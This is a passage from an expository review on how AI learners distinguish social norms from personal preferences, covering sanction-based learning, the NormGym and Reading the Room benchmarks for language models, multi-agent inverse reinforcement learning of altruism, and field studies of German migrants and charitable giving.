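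Other research on learning norms has not settled the matter either. Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues review 35 studies in *Norm mining, identification, and detection* (2026), asking how each distinguishes an individual's norms from a society's. They conclude that this part of the field "remains underdeveloped". Many methods call a behaviour a norm once its count passes a threshold, which can turn one agent's habit into a rule for everybody when there are few agents to watch. According to Alcaraz and colleagues, telling the two apart takes evidence that people enforce the rule or expect it of each other. They consider prohibitions without enforcement "fundamentally underdetermined from behavior alone", since people leave most possible actions undone because they have no use for them. The problem may be worse outside simulations. Alcaraz warns in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning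 Agent* (2026) that methods that can't separate personal norms from shared ones may be unsuitable for humans, who may have many norms of their own.

### Learning from punishment

*NormGym* notes that compliance only narrows down the possible norms, whereas a sanction points directly to an act that the community doesn't accept. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) presents agents that learn from sanctions. The agents have no list of candidate rules and don't know each other's rewards. They learn by trial and error, and they share a public record of who punished whom and what the punisher saw beforehand.

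In one of the two games, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Half of them get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. A colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so all the agents gain if they settle on one, but planting takes time that an agent could spend eating. Each agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey after eating, which makes shirkers easy to spot. Agents can also zap each other with a beam. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second zap soon afterwards takes 10 points from it.

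Each agent trains a classifier, a program that predicts from the public record whether the group would punish what the agent is looking at. The agent then receives a small extra reward for zapping when the classifier predicts punishment, and a penalty for zapping when it doesn't. This amplifies whatever pattern of punishment appears early on. Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on a single colour than groups without it, and they earned more on average, even after subtracting what they lost from being zapped.

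Some groups settled on planting blue berries, though none of the agents preferred blue. The experimenters set the agents' preferences themselves, so they know that the behaviour doesn't reflect those preferences. An outsider who watched the agents plant and eat blue berries and punish those who planted something else would have good reason to think they liked blue best. But the agents kept planting blue because they were punished for planting anything else and because, once blue dominates the field, a lone agent's red berries grow slowly.

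Vinitsky and colleagues' agents can therefore learn what the group punishes without knowing what anybody wants. But successful enforcement removes the evidence this method relies on. Once agents stop doing something, nobody punishes it, and the classifier may forget that it was ever punished. The researchers stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps. When they let it keep learning in their second game, which is about cleaning up pollution, the group's earnings rose early and then fell. They could not establish why, but they suggest forgetting as one possible explanation.

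Fifty million steps is far more than the apple farmers' 300, and training went on for hundreds of millions more. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan present their method's speed as an advantage of reasoning about explicit rules, but their learner also had a much easier task. It started with a short list of possible rules that included the right ones, a model of how the farm worked and full knowledge of what the other agents valued. Vinitsky's agents started with images of the game and had to learn how to move and eat while also creating the norms they were learning.

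Punishment can also mislead a learner about norms. An agent may zap a rival to get to a berry first, and this looks the same as disapproval in the public record. The objection in the tray story was ambiguous in the same way. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the first pattern their classifiers learned may have been simply that agents zap anyone who might compete for a visible berry.

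## Language models as newcomers: telling enforced rules from habits

A learner that has only seen people comply with a norm doesn't know what would happen to someone who broke it. It can find out by observing sanctions, although some acts that look like sanctions, such as zapping a rival to reach a berry first, have nothing to do with a norm.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a machine that learns to make arrows by watching the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used 9. An IRL program might work out which steps make an arrow fly and leave out the rest. But one man makes arrows 2.3 metres long, at least 60 centimetres longer than anyone else's,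 with brightly coloured feathers, and the others mock him. Their mockery is good evidence of a rule, because they would have little reason to care which feathers he used if dark ones were only a habit.

In the earlier calculation about people who all avoid an option, the probability of a norm could never exceed 0.50, because a shared aversion explained the behaviour equally well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a learner starts at 0.50 and then sees somebody take the option. A bystander objects 60 per cent of the time if there is a norm, and 5 per cent of the time if there is only a shared aversion. One objection then raises the probability of a norm to 0.92, while silence lowers it to 0.30.

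Vinitsky and colleagues therefore treat silence as approval whenever one agent could have punished another and didn't. They compare this to driving, where every moment that a driver within earshot doesn't honk counts as approval. A honk can also warn of danger, but they argue that context usually makes its meaning clear.

A pattern of behaviour can also spread through a group without anybody enforcing it. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* describes an experiment in which female fruit flies watched other females mate and then chose males of the same colour. The preference spread and became a local tradition. An observer who saw only the matings could mistake this tradition for an enforced rule.

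### Rules with no obvious purpose

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish important rules from what they call silly rules. A rule is important if obeying it directly benefits someone else, as when keeping to a speed limit makes an accident less likely. It is silly if obeying it brings no such material benefit, as with most dress codes. Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, give the further examples of rules about hairstyles and the rule in some societies that men wear trousers and not skirts. People can care a great deal about rules that are silly in this sense.

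Silly rules are useful for testing language models because the models' training data covers most familiar norms. If a model queues politely, nobody can tell whether it learned this from the people around it or from its training data. A rule that people in a certain café may move only on even-numbered turns is very unlikely to be in that data, and the model can't infer the rule from its benefits.

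Real communities may have silly rules for a reason. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, agents didn't know how many of their neighbours would punish a breach, and staying in the group was worthwhile only if more than half would. Silly rules gave agents more chances to find out how many would. When the researchers lowered the agents' confidence in enforcement, about three-quarters of the groups with the most silly rules survived for 250 time steps, keeping about half of their members on average. In groups with fewer silly rules, even the survivors lost most of their members. Silly rules helped only when enforcement required little of the agents, and they were just a burden when agents already knew how reliable enforcement was.

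Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, found another benefit of silly rules. Their agents ate berries of 24 colours, one of which poisoned them 100 steps later. A taboo on the poisonous berry helped because agents struggled to trace the delayed effect to its cause. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry helped them learn to punish violations and comply faster and more reliably, probably because it gave them more practice. An agent that hadn't learned which berry was poisonous couldn't tell which taboo was useful.

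A learner should expect some enforced rules to be silly, meaning that they do no direct good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a learner that treats all enforced rules as equally important will cut back on all of them equally when it can't follow them all. It would do better to give up the silly ones first.

### Two hundred steps in a café

*NormGym* tests whether a language model can learn a silly rule by joining a community that enforces it. The model controls a newcomer on a grid laid out as a café, and simple planning programs control the five to nine other agents. All but one of these agents follow the hidden norm. The other ignores it so that the newcomer can see what happens when someone breaks it. Whenever an agent breaks the norm, a red X marks that agent for one step.

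The 50 norms belong to four families:

| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Everyone leaves by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody moves on odd-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue bends two steps to the right before running straight back |
| Allocation | 11 | People in orange, green and blue shirts each have their own door |

The newcomer has its own errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. It earns 10 points for each of two goals, and loses 0.1 for each step, 5 for causing a collision and 20 for breaking the norm, which is enough to cancel the reward for both goals. At every step, the model writes down its guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess.

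Learning stops after 200 steps. The model then carries its last stated belief into six new episodes, three in the café and three in another setting, such as a bank or a library. Each episode is designed so that the shortest route breaks the norm. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without ever breaking the norm.

| | Joint success in the café | Joint success elsewhere | Share of goals reached in the café |
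|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was learning the rule. Four smaller open models scored at most 3.3 per cent in the café. These scores are for models available by September 2026, and later ones may do better.

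The human figure is based on only the best result for each norm, not the average result. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. The researchers wanted to check that people could solve the tasks. The figure shows that they could, but not that a typical person would beat Opus 5.

Joint success is a better measure than the number of breaches, because an agent can avoid every breach by doing nothing. The researchers also trained programs by trial and error, without a language model. When penalised for breaches and collisions, these programs waited on about 55 per cent of their steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they waited on every step. Like the Ik who hunted alone, they avoided breaking the rule by staying out of situations where it applied.

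### Learning mostly from one's own mistakes

The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the agents kept breaking norms and receiving sanctions. Beliefs improved most after the model's own violations and less after it saw someone else sanctioned. Most human participants, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others, or on both watching others and making their own mistakes.

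In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred at step 40 that nobody may move within a distance of 6 from an agent of another social group. Between then and step 96, other agents made 173 such moves without a sanction, but the model revised this inference only when it received a sanction itself.

Ordinary compliance is weak evidence that a rule exists, but these unpunished moves strongly suggested that there was none. Since *NormGym* sanctions every breach, a single unpunished move could refute the belief. Even if only one breach in ten were sanctioned, the chance of 173 breaches going unpunished would have been about one in 80 million. The model's memory held only the ten most recent steps and a few earlier sanctions, but at about three such moves per step, it would still have included roughly 30 counterexamples.

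A newcomer that learns this way has to break a community's rules to discover them. This does little harm in a simulated café, but the researchers have in mind robots in places like care homes, where residents would suffer the consequences of each mistake.

The models also inferred rules that didn't exist, much as the Bayesian rule learner on the apple farm did. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43 per cent were spurious and another 29 per cent only restated its instructions. For a norm about the shape of a queue, it correctly described how to join and move forward, but invented rules about an exit route and areas to keep out of. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under test, classified the rules, so these percentages depend on its judgment.

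The models did more than imitate what they saw. The researchers took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight and never identified the habit as the norm. It did worse on the other two, which both forbade a particular door. In one, it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the rule about the door.

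Training helped only a little. The researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Before training, it had no joint successes. The best version, trained both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' moves, had joint successes in 7 of 51 episodes (13.7 per cent). When the researchers gave this version a record of events and asked whether a move broke an unfamiliar norm, it was right 83.6 per cent of the time, up from 53.4 per cent before training. In the café, however, its beliefs hardly changed in response to what other agents did. A larger model might benefit more from the same training.

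### Copying the habits along with the rule

In the café, the red X appears immediately after the forbidden move, but people often respond to a breach with silence or exclusion, which makes it harder to work out what they object to. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) built a test around this kind of sanction in *Reading the Room*. A newcomer, played by the small model Gemma 3 4B, answers 50 hard multiple-choice questions alongside two members of an established community, both played by GPT-5 nano. The members share their answers and reasoning if the newcomer's message follows the community's norm, and otherwise reply "No response."

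The norms are again silly ones. A message might have to include a lightning-bolt emoji, contain fewer than 30 words or replace "and" with the invented word "drendal". At first the newcomer mostly watches the members talk to each other, and later it mostly takes part.

When the newcomer had only a memory of its last ten discussions, it answered fewer than 30 per cent of the questions correctly and rarely followed the norm. Replacing the small model with a version of Claude Sonnet didn't solve the problem. But the instructions in this condition only told the newcomer to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others wouldn't engage. They never mentioned norms, so the newcomer had to think of a hidden rule by itself.

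Wynn and colleagues then added what they call a normative module, which uses a second model to edit the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to resemble the members' messages.
- Infer + Edit first writes down a rule that the members seem to follow, then applies it.
- Theory of Mind estimates what each member believes the norm to be and combines these estimates into a rule.
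- Contrastive compares accepted messages with refused ones and looks for the difference.

The modules helped a good deal, but how much depended heavily on the model and the norm. Modules running Gemma 4 31B followed the norm about 69 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 35 per cent for GPT-5 nano and Qwen3 8B. Inserting a symbol was much easier than using a word an exact number of times. Small changes in wording also mattered. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B followed a rule to begin with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time, but the same rule with "zorbax" less than 2 per cent. A learner that understood the idea of an opening word would presumably have done about equally well on both.

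The researchers next gave individual members habits that the community didn't enforce. The modules that followed the norm best also copied these habits most, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. The modules that took sanctions into account copied somewhat less. Even so, when the norm required only a lightning-bolt symbol, the Theory of Mind module wrote that every response must contain the symbol, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

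Copying everything can be a sensible precaution. A newcomer can't tell from a refusal what was missing from the message, adding a star takes almost no effort, and exclusion does serious harm. Whether a newcomer copies the habits is a better test of understanding when copying them has a drawback. Wynn and colleagues cite research by Keupp and colleagues in which preschool children, who readily copy pointless actions, did so less when it had a drawback for them.

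For the models, the researchers therefore limited messages to 200 words and gave community members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or numbering at least twelve steps of reasoning. Both the newcomer and the module knew about the limit. With Gemma 4 31B, accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half under every module. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying the habits, which left no room for the norm and the answer. The drops were especially steep for the modules and models that had copied most before, which supports this explanation. However, sonnets in the members' messages might also make the real norm harder to notice.

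These results look worse than GPT-5.6 Sol's performance with the pausing agents in *NormGym*, but that test used a stronger model and only norms the model had already mastered. The test also marked the exact move that broke the norm. In the debate, the newcomer would have to find the cause of a refusal by changing one thing at a time, such as leaving out the star to see whether the others still replied. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should try to determine whether the community would have sanctioned a message without a particular feature.

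### When the examples fit two explanations

Both of these tests give the model enough evidence to find the right answer. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) withheld that evidence to see what models infer without it. Their example is a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment options. These doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant could conclude that the patient values making informed decisions, or that the patient likes family doctors.

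In the benchmark, a model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices made by one user. The user always picks the option that combines a certain value, such as avoiding harm, with a certain surface feature, such as formal language. The model must then predict which option the user would pick when one has the value and the other has the surface feature. Across nine models, the prediction was the option with the value only 30 per cent of the time, while guessing would give 50 per cent. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised this to 33 per cent, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent.

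More examples made almost no difference, just as watching the bench for longer didn't help. The predictions depended on the models' prior bias towards the surface feature. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value isn't always the reasonable choice. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from April 2025 or earlier, so their scores are poor evidence about current models.

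The same design could test the confusion between norms and preferences more directly. The examples would show someone avoiding something both forbidden and unpleasant. The test would then pair a forbidden but pleasant option with a permitted but unpleasant one.

### What an objection leaves open

The café and debate tests measure whether a model can tell norms from habits, but not whether it can tell norms from dislikes. The other agents in the café have errands but no feelings about doors, and the debaters follow their norm because their instructions require it. A model could therefore get a perfect score without judging whether anyone likes leaving by the left door.

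Sanctions are weaker evidence for separating norms from dislikes, because people also object to things they personally dislike. The earlier calculation assumed that people who merely shared an aversion would object 5 per cent of the time. That may be reasonable for someone eating fish at home, but in a shared kitchen, people who hate the smell might object 40 per cent of the time even if no rule forbids cooking fish. One objection would then raise the probability of a norm only from 0.50 to 0.60. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much enforcement may be even simpler, with people becoming less friendly towards someone whose unfamiliar behaviour makes them uncomfortable.

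Even when a sanction does reflect a norm, it doesn't show how much a particular person gives up by following it. A learner that sees the neighbours scowl at someone on the forbidden bench can infer a rule, but not how much B likes sitting there.

A sanction also doesn't show that anyone endorses the rule. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* notes that people may comply for purely practical reasons. People who punish violations may have practical reasons too. They may have learned when to punish by watching others, a process that *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* investigates, and they can enforce a norm that most of them privately reject.

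In the berry game, Köster and colleagues rewarded agents for punishing taboo-breakers. The punisher gains a net 15 points, and the taboo-breaker loses 35. The forbidden berry is harmless and worth 4 points, the same as any other. An observer who watched trained agents avoid that berry and punish anyone who ate it could correctly infer a taboo. But the agents enforce the taboo because punishing earns them points, not because they dislike the berry.

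## Simulated cooks in different teams: separating a person's own rewards from social motives

Sanctions can reveal that a group has a rule, but not what its members would do without it. Watching a member move to another group might reveal that. Villin and Dimitrakakis worked out when this approach works for a different social motive, concern for other people. A cook who leaves a tomato within a colleague's reach may want the soup made or may want the colleague to do well. An observer who only sees those two cooks together may be unable to tell which.

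### Own reward plus a share of everyone else's

Villin and Dimitrakakis model an agent's motives as a sum:

total reward = personal reward + altruism level × average personal reward of teammates

An agent with an altruism level of 0 values only its own reward. At a level of 1, it values its teammates' average reward as much as its own, and at a negative level, its total reward rises when theirs falls. Suppose an agent gets a personal reward of 1 while its two teammates get 4 and 2, an average of 3. If its altruism level is 0.5, its total reward is 1 + 0.5 × 3, or 2.5. If the level is −0.5, its total reward is 1 − 0.5 × 3, or −0.5.

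The model assumes that agents know what their teammates want, and that each agent is equally altruistic towards everyone. An agent's personal reward depends only on the situation and its own actions.

The equation resembles the one for the bench, with altruism in place of the norm cost. But a learner has a big advantage here, because the agent takes the same personal reward and altruism level into every team. Only the teammates change, so each new team provides fresh evidence about the same unknowns.

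### Why one team is not enough

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that many different rewards can explain a single Nash equilibrium, a pattern of play in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis use a noisier equilibrium, in which each agent follows the softmax rule given how the others behave. They find that observing only one team still leaves the personal rewards ambiguous, even if the learner already knows everyone's altruism level.

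For example, suppose one cook earns 1 for delivering a soup. Another earns 0.9 for picking it up, loses 0.1 for every further step spent carrying it, and earns nothing for delivering it. Both value a reward 0.9 times as much for each step it is delayed, and neither can put the soup down except to deliver it. Picking up a soup and delivering it any given number of steps later is then worth exactly the same to both cooks. They will therefore behave identically, although the first likes delivering soup and the second likes picking it up.

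Substitutes like this credit the agent for reaching certain situations and take the credit back when it leaves them. The credits have to match where the agent's actions lead, which can depend on its teammates. Suppose a substitute gives a credit of 1 for a full pot. If the cook's partner will take a tomato from the table and fill the pot with probability 0.8, the substitute has to add 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, to the reward for leaving a tomato there. If that probability is 0.2, it has to add 0.18. The cook's personal reward for leaving the tomato has to be the same with either partner, so this substitute can't fit both teams.

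Crediting a full pot with 4 in the second team would bring the two figures into line, but the credits would also have to do the same for every other action in every situation. Villin and Dimitrakakis state a "rank condition", which holds when no credits can do this except by adding the same constant to all the rewards. The condition requires the two sets of teammates to behave differently enough to change what the agent's own actions lead to.

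This approach adapts a proof by Cao and colleagues in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) about watching someone in two environments, but it varies the person's teammates instead of the environment.

If an agent cares about others, the learner also has to work out the rewards of that agent's teammates. Villin and Dimitrakakis conclude that the learner can recover everyone's personal rewards up to a constant if every agent appears in two teams that satisfy the rank condition. The constant doesn't matter, since adding 5 to every reward changes nobody's choices. They also conclude that the learner can recover the altruism levels exactly, without knowing them in advance. Putting every agent in two teams takes only one spare agent. For example, three cooks who work in pairs can form three teams, and each cook appears in two of them.

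There is at least one exception. If every agent has an altruism level of −1, a bonus that everyone receives in some situation cancels out, because each agent gains the bonus and loses the same amount through its teammates' average. In every possible team, the agents would behave the same with or without the bonus.

The rank condition can also nearly fail in an ordinary kitchen. What a cook is carrying depends almost entirely on that cook, so the two soup carriers would remain hard to tell apart with nearly any partner. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the condition is hard to check in practice, and use Bayesian methods to infer what they can from whichever teams are available.

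### Two ways to work backwards

The first method, the Direct Reward Posterior, takes a candidate set of personal rewards and altruism levels and calculates how each team would play under it, and therefore how probable the observed behaviour would be. It is slow because it has to solve for a new equilibrium for every candidate.

The second method, the Policy-Oriented Reward Posterior, first estimates how each team behaves, without modelling why. It then gives more weight to candidate rewards under which that behaviour is close to sensible. Villin and Dimitrakakis tried two measures of closeness. The "imitation gap" is the most that any agent could gain by changing its behaviour. The "stability gap" compares what each agent does with what it would do under the softmax rule, given the others' behaviour, and is much quicker to calculate.

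They first tested the methods on randomly generated games with three players, 512 situations and five actions. Four agents formed four different teams, with altruism levels anywhere from −5 to 5. All the methods received the same total number of demonstrations, so watching several teams meant seeing less of each. On the error scale, 0 is perfect and 1 is what random guessing would achieve:

| Method | Error in altruism, four teams | Error in altruism, one team |
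|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented, stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Policy-oriented, imitation gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| MAMQL | not tested | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | not tested | 3.313 |

The researchers adapted MAMQL and MAAIRL, two existing IRL methods for several agents, to the altruism equation but not to several teams. With the stability gap, using observations of four teams instead of one reduced the error in inferred altruism to about a fifteenth and the error in inferred personal rewards to about a seventh.

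The direct method did surprisingly well with one team, given that one team leaves the rewards ambiguous. This was partly because the simulated agents played the equilibrium that the method assumes, and because its prior favoured some possible rewards over others. It did less well in four-player games, where its estimates got worse as it received more demonstrations.

The prior also matters when there are several teams. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior over rewards almost flat, both methods' estimates of personal rewards became no better than guesses. The methods' success therefore depends partly on reasonable assumptions about what agents are likely to want. The simulated agents were also moderately consistent, and the researchers found that inference became difficult when agents were very erratic or perfectly consistent.

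### The helpful cook who got in the way

The second test used a small kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players make and deliver tomato soup. Three cooks took turns working in pairs. One got a personal reward for delivering soup, one for cooking it and one for both. All had altruism levels between −0.25 and 0, so they ranged from mildly spiteful to indifferent. They could help each other by passing ingredients across a table, or harm each other by blocking the pot.

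After watching the cooks, each learner built a replacement for one of them. The replacement pursued the personal reward inferred for the cook it replaced, plus the remaining cook's inferred reward multiplied by a new altruism level. The researchers tried altruism levels from −8 to 8 and compared the remaining cook's performance with how that cook would have performed beside a replacement that knew the true rewards.

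| Method | Teams watched | Error in altruism | Error in personal rewards | Error in how well the partner did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented, stability gap | 3 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Policy-oriented, stability gap | 1 | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

The learner trained on all three pairs could produce a generous cook, although none of those pairs included one. With MAMQL, raising the altruism level didn't improve the partner's results and sometimes made them worse.

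MAMQL estimated the cooks' altruism fairly accurately, but its estimates of what they wanted were much less accurate. Suppose a cook often stands in front of the pot to annoy a colleague, and a learner infers that the cook likes standing there. A replacement teammate built to be kind to that cook will keep the spot free and may neglect the soup the cook actually wants. Making the replacement kinder will only increase its effort towards the wrong goal. An assistant that mistakes compliance for preference could likewise give people more of what they had only put up with.

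The simulated cooks kept the same altruism level throughout, but people may not. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) had 300 people in the United States play a similar game, in which they could pass onions to a player with a longer walk. A program controlled the other player, which the participants did not know. In the second round, the participants had the longer walk, and half of them received help. Those people shared considerably more in the third round than in the first, while the others hardly changed. A learner that assumed a fixed altruism level would have to attribute the increase to something else.

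Oliveira and colleagues also used IRL to learn separate reward functions from the participants who identified as Latino and those who identified as White. In the first round, the Latino group had shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered and the White group 0.14, with a lot of variation within each group. The reward function learned from the Latino group gave a higher value to an onion on the sharing counter. The researchers then used the learned values in a program that decided whether to donate money. But they had measured only what people did, not their beliefs or intentions. Someone who shared because they thought it was expected would have raised the learned value of sharing just as much as someone who enjoyed it, and the program would have applied that value in a setting where nobody expected anything.

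### Changing kitchens to separate a liking from a norm

Villin and Dimitrakakis don't discuss norms. If a kitchen required its cooks to help each other, their model would count the cooks' obedience as altruism. The rest of this section extends their idea to norms, and their proofs and experiments don't cover the extension.

Suppose Dana works some shifts in a strict kitchen, where colleagues frown on eating leftovers, and others in a relaxed kitchen where nobody minds. Leaving the food alone is worth 0. Eli works in the same two kitchens, and each of them does 100 shifts in each:

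| | Shifts eating leftovers, strict kitchen | Shifts eating leftovers, relaxed kitchen | Estimated personal reward | Estimated norm cost in the strict kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 18 | 62 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Eli | 18 | 18 | −1.5 | 0 |

As before, the logarithm of the odds gives the total reward. For Dana that is log(18/82), or −1.5, in the strict kitchen and log(62/38), or 0.5, in the relaxed one. The relaxed kitchen has no norm, so 0.5 must be Dana's personal reward, and the norm in the strict kitchen must lower the total reward by 2.0. After 100 shifts in each kitchen, the standard errors are about 0.2 for the personal reward and 0.3 for the norm's effect. Eli behaves the same in both kitchens and apparently just doesn't like leftovers. Observing both cooks in the relaxed kitchen reveals this difference between them, as privacy did in the bench example.

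The calculation depends on knowing that nobody minds in the relaxed kitchen. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's model, an agent has one altruism level for all teams, but each kitchen can have its own norm cost. Two kitchens give the learner two totals for three unknowns, and a third kitchen adds one more total and one more unknown. If colleagues in the relaxed kitchen minded slightly, with a norm cost of 1, Dana's personal reward would be 1.5 and the strict kitchen's norm cost would be 3. Watching more cooks in the same kitchens wouldn't help the learner detect this, because they could behave the same way if they all liked leftovers a little more and both norms were a little stronger.

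The learner needs outside evidence of how strong the norms are, such as objections or people's answers to questions. If it knew their relative strengths, it wouldn't need a norm-free group. For example, if it learned that the penalty from disapproval was three times as large in the strict kitchen as in the relaxed one, the difference of 2 would imply penalties of 3 and 1. This assumes the penalty is the same for newcomers as for long-time workers.

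### Germans who crossed the old border

*Wind of Change?*, by Boelmann, Raute and Schönberg (2024), studies real people who changed groups. After German reunification in 1990, many people moved between the former East and West, which had opposite norms about mothers' work. East German ideology had branded mothers without jobs as parasites, while West Germans had a derogatory word, "raven mother", for those with jobs. A learner could not tell from either place what mothers would choose without a norm. Comparing the two would at best reveal the combined effect of pressure to work in the East and pressure to stay at home in the West.

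The comparison would also include differences unrelated to norms. In 2007, 37.4 per cent of children under three in the East attended daycare, compared with 8.1 per cent in the West. A mother who worked less after moving west might have done so because she could not find a daycare place for her child.

To hold such things constant, Boelmann and colleagues used social security records to compare migrants with women who had grown up locally, worked for the same employer and had similar careers, all of whom had their first child between 2003 and 2006. Four years after the birth, mothers from the East who had moved west were 7.9 percentage points more likely to be in regular work than their West German colleagues. The gap was 9.4 points for women who had worked in the West for two to four years before giving birth, and still 8.5 points for those who had worked there for more than eight. A learner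 built on the assumption that these women left East German norms behind when they moved would infer that they had a stronger personal liking for work. That may be true, but they could also have brought with them East German ideas of what a good mother does.

West German women who moved East adapted. Those with less than two years' work there were 4.9 points less likely to be in regular work than their East German colleagues, but the gap almost vanished among those who had been there for four years or more. West German women who worked in the East for at least 18 months, then returned to the West and had a child there, were about 5 points more likely to be in regular work than similar women who had never left. Boelmann and colleagues take this as a sign that living in the East changed the women's values or beliefs. If so, the move changed the preferences that a learner would have used it to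 measure.

People also choose where they work, whereas Villin and Dimitrakakis could assign their simulated agents to any team. If the cooks who most enjoy leftovers quit the strict kitchen, a learner that compares the two staffs will wrongly attribute some of the difference in their tastes to the norm. Following one person through both kitchens avoids this problem, unless the person moved because their tastes had changed.

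Boelmann and colleagues had to compare different women because each woman has a first child only once. They calculated that if unmeasured differences between migrants and locals mattered as much as the measured ones, the 7.9-point gap would still lie between 7.2 and 8.6. In survey data, East German women who had moved west had much the same attitudes to careers as those who had stayed. Selection is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap, but this doesn't settle whether the women were following a norm or a preference.

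### Norms that hold everywhere

Moving a person between groups cannot reveal the part of a norm's penalty that is the same in every group. Suppose all kitchens disapprove of eating from customers' plates, with a penalty of 4 in the most relaxed kitchen and 6 in the strictest. Dana would like the food, with a personal reward of 1, so her total reward runs from −3 to −5. A learner that assumes the most relaxed kitchen has no such norm will infer a personal reward of −3. It will attribute the strictest kitchen's extra penalty of 2 to the norm, but will count the 4 that all kitchens share as Dana's own dislike.

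Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that in some games, a learner that watches an agent respond to one fixed partner can't be sure of choosing well against that agent later, even with unlimited observations. They propose that the learner act as the partner and vary its own behaviour. A ranger patrol, for instance, can change its routes to find out what poachers are after. Under the conditions they study, the remaining loss then shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of interactions, so four times as many would halve it. But a household assistant can't change what a whole society disapproves of. Experimenters can sometimes remove social pressure from a single decision, such as whether to answer the door to a charity collector, but this is harder with a norm that people apply to themselves.

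When people everywhere avoid the same thing, the learner has to judge whether a universal norm or a universal aversion is more plausible. For the smell of fish, an aversion was more likely. Incest is much harder to judge because nearly every society forbids it and most people also find it repellent. Observing people who move between existing societies would not show how much of the avoidance would remain without the rule.

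## Donations at the door: measuring social pressure by letting people avoid it

Some social pressure lasts only as long as an encounter, so a person who finds it awkward to turn away a charity collector can avoid the awkwardness by not being home. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, used this to distinguish people who give because they like giving from people who give because they dislike saying no. They told some households when a collector would call, then recorded who opened the door.

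### Two people who both say yes

Suppose Rosa and Tom each answer the door to a collector. Rosa enjoys giving and wouldn't mind refusing. Tom would rather keep his money but hates to say no. The figures are invented, and the personal reward of giving already takes account of the money spent:

| | Personal reward of giving | Social cost of refusing | Total reward if they give | Total reward if they refuse | Chance of giving |
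|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Tom | −1 | 3 | −1 | −3 | 0.88 |

Giving is worth 2 more than refusing to both Rosa and Tom, so the softmax rule with σ at 1 gives them the same chance of donating. A learner that sees only what they do at the door can't tell them apart, just as it couldn't tell A from B on the bench. But the visit is worth about +1.8 to Rosa and −1.2 to Tom, averaging in their occasional refusals, while missing it is worth 0 to both. If they know when the collector is coming, Rosa has a reason to stay in and Tom has a reason to go out.

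Whether people let the visit happen shows how they rank it against an hour without the pressure, while their behavior during it shows only how they rank giving against refusing. Changes of team allowed a similar comparison for the simulated cooks.

DellaVigna and colleagues' model also lets people choose how much to give:

total reward = value of money kept + value of giving − social pressure

The value of giving can come from caring about the charity or from enjoying the act, and the experiment doesn't separate these. Social pressure is greatest for someone who gives nothing. It falls steadily as the gift grows and reaches zero at $10, which was the median donation. Anyone who misses the visit escapes it completely. The two motives therefore lead to different predictions:

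| | If people give because they like to | If people give only under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the door after a warning | More often | Less often |
| Adding an easy way to refuse the visit | No further change | Even less often |
| Giving at the door after a warning | More often | Less often |
| Giving by post or online instead | Sometimes | Never |

### Flyers on the doorknobs

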